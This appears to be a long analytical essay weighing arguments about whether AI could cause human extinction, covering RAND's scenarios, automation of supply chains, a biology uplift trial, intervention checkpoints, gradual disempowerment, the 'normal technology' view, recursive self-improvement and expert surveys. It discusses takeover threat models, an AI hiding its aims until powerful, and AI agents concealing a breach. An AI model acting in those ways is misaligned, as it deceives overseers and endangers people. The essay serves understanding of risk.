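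Chess also has no luck and no hidden information. A comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argues that when the world is very uncertain, an advantage in intelligence may matter only on average over a long time, and may not decide a single contest. For example, a player with a 45 percent chance of winning each game has less than a 0.1 percent chance of winning most of 1,001 games. A machine might be able to turn a takeover into a long series of small contests. If it had to succeed in a single attempt, luck would matter much more, and failure would put people on their guard.

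The most important difference is what counts as winning. A chess player wins by trapping one king, often with many of the opponent's pieces still on the board. An AI might similarly defeat humanity by taking control of a few crucial systems, leaving most people alive. The comparison with Stockfish therefore supports the premise that AI would defeat us better than it supports extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a more intelligent machine is more likely to reach whatever outcome it is steering toward. To predict that everyone dies, we also need to know that people couldn't survive that outcome. They answer with a claim about machines' goals rather than their strength. Most goals take resources, they argue, and a machine that covered the planet with power plants would kill people without having to hunt them.

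### What RAND found

RAND, an American research organization best known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to answer Marcus's question in detail. Its 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came from a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician who all began as skeptics. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

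The RAND researchers concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible threat, though even a very high death rate might not cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 alive, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in about 1.7 million. The team thought engineered pathogens could in principle be nearly that lethal. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach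 them in some other way.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The amount needed weighs less than the plastic people produce in a year. Production near that scale would be hard to hide from international monitors, though, and the warming would not be immediate.

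These findings support Marcus on how difficult extinction would be. They also weaken his case, because people who know a good deal about war looked for ways to kill everyone and could not rule out two of them. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

RAND's method is better at showing that a particular threat could kill everyone than at ruling out every possible threat. The study covers three threats we already understand, and a superintelligence might invent another, as Sable does. Allowing for that is sensible, but an unknown weapon is a poor basis for near certainty. If we blame every failure to find a workable method on a lack of human imagination, no study could ever count against the claim.

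The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

The requirement for an objective is the most debatable. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because the AI would have to keep working to finish off the survivors. But people have driven many species to extinction without wanting to. Richards and colleagues, who are skeptics, list competition for resources and changes to the environment among the usual ways one species drives another extinct. They add that the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period, and that many of the victims were presumably more intelligent than plants. They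 mean this as evidence that intelligence isn't what makes a species dangerous, but it is also evidence that a species can wipe out others without planning to.

The evidence on persuasion and secrecy is better. AI can already out-argue champion debaters on policy questions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stayed hidden for days, but RAND's scenarios would need secrecy for much longer. The four requirements are also linked, because an AI able to run mines and factories without people would probably be good at planning and persuasion too. Treating them as independent would therefore make extinction look less likely than it is.

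### Whether machines could manage without us

RAND's fourth requirement is the safeguard that Pinker relies on, because an AI that killed everyone while it still needed people would also destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group, calls this a form of "murder-suicide". The date when machines could do without people therefore matters a great deal.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years AI systems and robots could run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, and keep expanding, even if every human had died. Her co-author Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

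Lee's main reason is that physical machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots lack anything as good as a human hand, and they are much less durable than the human body, which can work for decades. Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge. She thinks present robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies.

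Suppose companies build 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. The total built would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. If output tripled every year, the total would pass 100 million in the tenth. Lee has numbers of this size in mind, so Cotra's forecast requires either very fast growth or a different route. She suggests that a superintelligence might develop tiny machines based on biology instead of using steel robots.

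Cotra and Lee also discuss an earlier stage, when AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. The AI's dependence on these workers would protect humanity from extinction, but it would not protect the other eight billion people.

### Evidence from a biology laboratory

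An attacker who used AI to make a biological weapon would not have to wait for an automated economy, but would still need laboratory skills.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners such skills. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

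The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The table compares the result with the researchers' assumptions when they planned the trial, and with a forecast by subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions).

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
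| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse. Only five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the difference means very little. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

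Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

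The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people have become better at using them. The trial also measured how the average volunteer performed, while the danger comes from the rare person with unusual skill and determination. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that counting on the difficulty of hands-on work may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. However, the trial's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, so even those who succeeded were a long way from having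 a weapon.

Developers have since become more cautious. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Companies use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, so reaching one doesn't prove that anybody could carry out an attack. The higher threshold matters more for extinction because no known disease has come close to killing everyone.

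### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

If an AI needs weapons, factories and human help before it can destroy us, people should have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Richards and colleagues give the fullest version, pointing out that people supply AI with its energy, chips and data centers, so a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve us, much as we do with the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, construction and chipmaking, and every major step toward that gives people a chance to reconsider. Governments can also refuse to build weapons of mass destruction that AI controls.

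Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is to not build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would be useless once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. Banks and power grids might also come to depend on it so much that switching it off would cause serious damage.

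These objections depend heavily on how Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence. They define it as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every field, so it can do a great deal by definition. But even with money and stolen passwords, it would still need people or machines to do physical work such as mining copper. Cotra and Lee's discussion suggests that the automated economy is a more serious barrier than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

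A better objection is that people might pass this checkpoint willingly. The last robot factory needed to make humans unnecessary would look like a good investment, and a country that refused to build it might fall behind one that did. In the darker ending of "AI 2027", people hand over control because the system is useful and seems obedient.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but that checkpoint works only if developers can recognize a dangerous system and agree not to build it. Models have repeatedly gained abilities that nobody predicted, and tools for examining their inner workings can produce convincing but false explanations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. As for agreement, no leading company stopped work when the 2023 open letter asked for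 a six-month pause. Company leaders did call for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that attitudes can change, though it is easier for a company to ask for limits on everyone than to stop alone.

The argument also gives too little weight to the possibility that people will have a chance to intervene and not use it. OpenAI staff had such chances before the Hugging Face breach, but they missed the warning signs.

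Having many checkpoints helps most if they fail for unrelated reasons. With five such checkpoints and a 60 percent chance of stopping the danger at each, people would miss all five about 1 percent of the time. If there is also a 20 percent chance that competition between companies or countries makes everyone ignore every warning, the chance of missing all five rises to about 21 percent, and adding more checkpoints would barely reduce it. Skeptics who rely on this argument need to show that the same pressure would not defeat every safeguard.

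Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we would learn much from early successes. An AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so a method that controls the first might fail on the second. Kraus replies that they don't explain why the difference between the two should be so sharp. If abilities grow in small steps, people can learn from smaller failures and use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, but if abilities grow in one large jump, only the last checkpoint might matter.

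### A route without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, through steps that can each seem reasonable to those who take them. This could happen without an attack, a sudden jump in AI ability or any machine plotting against people.

They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But these systems also need people's work. Businesses sell coffee to ordinary consumers because consumers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labor. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labor, a share that has changed little in over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If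 AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every task, that reason for the economy to serve people disappears.

Competition would drive the change. A company that has a person check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in a second. Young people will see less point in spending years learning a skill that AI may soon take over, which will make the economy even more dependent on AI. Governments that get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies will have less reason to care what their citizens want. People could try to use politics to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that profit from replacing them will have more and more money to influence politics and public opinion.

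Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60. AI then increases output to 1,000 units, and people receive 100 through shares and welfare payments. They are richer than before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 10%. If AI businesses then compete for land and energy and drive the prices of everything people need to four times their old level, those 100 units will buy only what 25 used to, less than half of what people could buy before AI.

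The outcome could be different if people kept ownership of the machines or taxed them heavily. Retired people already live without working, and politicians pay close attention to them. However, their countries still depend on other people's labor, so their situation does not show what would happen in a country that needed no human labor. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at many jobs, much of the pressure would ease.

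Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case for a loss of influence than for extinction. They argue that people without influence might eventually be unable to get even food and shelter, because machines would use the same land and energy more profitably. This could also happen to isolated communities that might survive a pandemic, since they need land too. But a wealthy economy could feed a few million people at almost no cost, and some human owners or officials would probably want it to. People would die out this way only if no human or machine with any remaining power cared enough to set aside a small part of the planet for us.

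## "AI as Normal Technology": will there be time to adapt?

If AI changes the world slowly, people will have more chances to prevent a sudden attack or a gradual loss of control. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out the most developed skeptical theory of AI's future. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor wrote it. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

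Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and their theory doesn't depend on AI staying weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more interested in the essay. A guide in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, warned these readers that they might have misunderstood it.

### From invention to everyday use

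Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent a method (such as the large language model), companies build products with it, and people adopt those products. Each stage moves at its own speed. Electricity did little for factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organized workers.

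Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Such errors are hard to find in a complicated model. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

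Unreliability slows adoption too. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent of its tasks, a company can hand those tasks over. But if it might fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reports that his research group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

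### Ability is not the same as power

The misalignment argument infers that a sufficiently capable machine would gain power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Our brains are nearly the same as our distant ancestors' brains, but we have far more power because we have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and they expect AI alone to have a large advantage in relatively few tasks.

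"AI as Normal Technology" admits that chess is one of the exceptions, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. It attributes this to chess rewarding fast calculation, which most real tasks don't. It argues that in some other areas, such as forecasting elections, so much depends on chance that people are already close to the best possible performance.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not refute this, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and people often give to charity willingly. But the experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, since AI's lead over champion debaters depended on writing faster and at greater length than they could.

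### Ordinary controls

Many safety researchers try to give powerful AI good goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that much power. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and giving it only the permissions it needs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either the person would start approving everything automatically or the company would lose business to a competitor that skipped the check.

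Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order medicines after testing it on old records. The agent can order only from an approved list, a pharmacist gets an alert about any unusual dose, and all ordering stops automatically if the total doubles within an hour. None of these protections requires the agent to have good values.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think dangerous systems would fail earlier, easier tests. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, the company would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. But a more capable system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They consider this an important engineering problem, but think developers can work on it by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect deception. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", disputes the idea that control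 is enough without alignment in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. This is a good reason for optimism while AI is unreliable. But if it becomes reliable, the same desire to save money will encourage companies to remove the people in charge, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

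### Policies that don't depend on one forecast

Since nobody knows which forecast is right, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments (nonproliferation), because a single leak could defeat such a policy and, in the meantime, defenders would have less access to good tools.

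The Hugging Face breach supports them on the last point, because the company had to analyze the attack with an open model after commercial models refused to help. But attackers can download open models too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, so this part of their advice does depend on a forecast.

A later article, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, distinguishes the "normal technology" argument about jobs, which relies on slow adoption, from the argument about misuse, which relies on resilience. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not slow down a terrorist, who doesn't need a regulator's approval or a reorganized workplace, so society has to build defenses. The article warns that governments that don't invest in these defenses may be forced into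 harsher and less effective measures.

### Michael I. Jordan and the market for AI

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, also treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In an October 2026 interview with the newspaper *Libération*, which Cerf (2026) published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he asked what AI companies are selling. He said an assistant that manages someone's shopping and calendar may be useful but doesn't justify the enormous spending, and that most children want a human teacher. Businesses are adopting AI, he said, but many would rather run Chinese open models themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks this could be an "existential threat" to those two companies.

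This adds a reason for slow adoption unrelated to safety or habit, which is that people may not want the product. But it is less reassuring about extinction, because AI may spread faster if businesses switch to cheap open models, and the technology would survive the collapse of two companies.

Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says no step in Geoffrey Hinton's argument for it is credible. However, he describes Hinton as believing that we have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. In 2023, Hinton argued that digital models learn differently from brains and that their way may be better, which is closer to the opposite of what Jordan describes.

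Like LeCun, Jordan blames the Hugging Face breach on bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Engineers do sometimes destroy things on purpose, as when carmakers crash cars into walls, but they keep bystanders away. His criticism therefore applies better to OpenAI's weak containment than to the decision to test what the models could do.

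### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best example of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Driverless cars improve through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving again, but their progress has taken more than two decades because each round puts people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the market has rewarded caution. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety, and Cruise fell behind after losing its license. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, became the leader.

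Even Waymo, the leading driverless car company, works under restrictions. California allows driverless cars only with state permits, which it can suspend, as it did with Cruise's in October 2023. Waymo has also recalled its software several times since 2024, once after a car hit a telephone pole, even though the company's own analyses find that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

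This is what the theory predicts, but driverless cars are an unusually favorable case. A crash is easy to see and to blame on someone, regulators can revoke a license, and a company has to build every car. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that social media was different because its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

### Coding agents

Programmers adopted AI much faster. But in June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands and can answer for. AI mainly speeds up writing the code, which Narayanan estimates was about a third of the work before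 AI.

Suppose a new feature takes 30 days, 10 of which go to writing code. If AI does the coding in one day, the feature still takes 21 days. Even if coding took no time, the feature would take 20 days, so the team could work at most 1.5 times as fast.

AI companies have gone further in their own research, changing how they work in months rather than decades. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code it merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). By August, Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to an Anthropic report cited in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding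 agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

Using more AI does not necessarily speed up progress, so METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power, and released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If both figures are right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is more than the 1.5 times that instant coding would allow in the example above, so AI would have to be speeding up other parts of the research too.

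The estimate is very uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but outsiders can't check how much there was.

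### Do the brakes work inside a laboratory?

The main objection to the theory is that AI research can avoid most of the things that usually slow adoption. A company doesn't need customers or a regulator to approve a tool that its own researchers use. They understand AI, are eager to try it, and can often test a new training method by running it and measuring the result. AI might therefore speed up its own development, a cycle that I. J. Good described in 1965 and researchers now call recursive self-improvement.

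Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic said only that it might pass it soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

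Much depends on whether it does compound. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast. The next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months. But suppose half of the original 12 months goes to experiments that AI can't speed up. The generations then take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, so progress still accelerates, but no generation ever takes less than six months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though one could appear later.

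Narayanan answered some of these arguments in September, after Anthropic published its figures on automation. He expects that even if AI can do every task people know how to specify, people will still be needed for the essential work between those tasks, which nobody can fully describe. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every company uses similar models for research, their ideas may become too similar. METR's November estimate is some evidence against his view, because progress on well-defined tasks seems to have accelerated along with automation, but it doesn't show that AI can supply judgment and original ideas, which are harder to measure.

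He also answers that recursive self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs clinical trials with thousands of people, which can take 10 to 15 years, and a better AI can't avoid them by reasoning alone.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to cure every disease by 2028. It is a weaker reply to fears about safety, because an AI can break into computers without going through slow steps like clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own tests, where the company had turned off many of the ordinary controls that their theory relies on. Causing extinction from inside a laboratory would be harder, because RAND's scenarios all require control of physical systems,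 where the outside world could still slow an AI down.

Narayanan, one of the leading skeptics, now treats recursive self-improvement as a possible exception to his theory. In his July keynote, he said the theory is correct "unless and until" something like it causes a sudden break with the past. In September he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could end human control. He thinks governments should regulate that loop, which is what concerned researchers fear most, rather than set limits based on computing power.

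### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in Asterisk with three of their best-known opponents, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027". *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points on which they agree.

The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. They therefore mainly dispute whether it will arrive that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience in the real world, and they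 expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. When the article appeared, the other three gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

They also agree on a good deal of policy. They think nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give today's systems autonomous control of data centers or nuclear weapons. Independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and governments should watch for rapid progress in secret, which could be catastrophic. They also want the public to learn about AI's latest capabilities quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions in the METR report.

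Some of their shared predictions now look too cautious. They expected that AI would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, and that it would probably not discover new science independently by early 2029. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were organizing their own work for days, and a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is new science if mathematics counts as science. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and that prediction may still turn out to be right.

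### How much time is left?

AI's success in mathematics has changed some people's views about how quickly it will advance. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

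Patel admits that AI is better at solving well-defined mathematical problems than at asking new questions, but he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to find methods that work, so trying thousands of small ideas would be much more valuable to the companies. This is plausible, though the most important idea may be one that nobody has thought of yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also granted that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful in ordinary jobs.

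In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that over the next three years AI will rapidly improve itself through better software alone, without needing much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo, who debated him, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, his median date for strong AGI was 2028. That November it was 2030, but a year later he expected superintelligence in 2027.

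The alignment researcher Paul Christiano falls between them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their estimates are not hugely different and that society needs a workable plan in either case. Someone who accepts Erdil's figures can expect about 14 years to adapt, but also has to prepare for a 10 to 20 percent chance of having less than three.

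## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: what expert probabilities are worth

Erdil and Kokotajlo were answering the same question, but most published estimates of the danger from AI are answers to different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent and Paul Christiano at 46 percent.

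Christiano's 2023 estimate of 46 percent was for the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects newer examples. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking a large group the same question.

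### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which is the best documented. The group invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and offered to pay participants. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, responded.

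Each of them received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period. The median in the table is the middle answer when the answers are put in order.

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
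| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In the second row, people asked only about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about all the ways AI could ruin humanity. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, because losing control is one of those ways and can't be more probable than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

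The medians exaggerate the contradiction, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent as soon as half say 10 or more. According to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, the share who answered 10 percent or more ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent across the three versions. That shift of about ten points doubled the median, while the mean rose by only three to five points.

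Wording matters much more for dates. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

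A study by the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, found a much larger effect. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than with the usual format, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million.

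AI Impacts replies that nobody has replicated the result, and that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good defense against the charge that "5 percent" just means "practically zero". But if a few examples about lightning can change people's answers that much, many of them probably had no settled number in mind to begin with.

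Survey probabilities also don't always refer to extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey questions also covered permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some evidence, including respondents' written comments, suggests the share was low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports chances above 10 percent of a catastrophe within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, but its definition of catastrophe falls far short of extinction.

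### Who answers, and who was asked

Since 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, worried researchers might have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best reply is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for that figure.

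That reply defends the sample, but if people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may owe little to expertise. Five percent is a natural answer for someone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This could be because studying the subject made them more worried, or because people who were already worried were more likely to study it.

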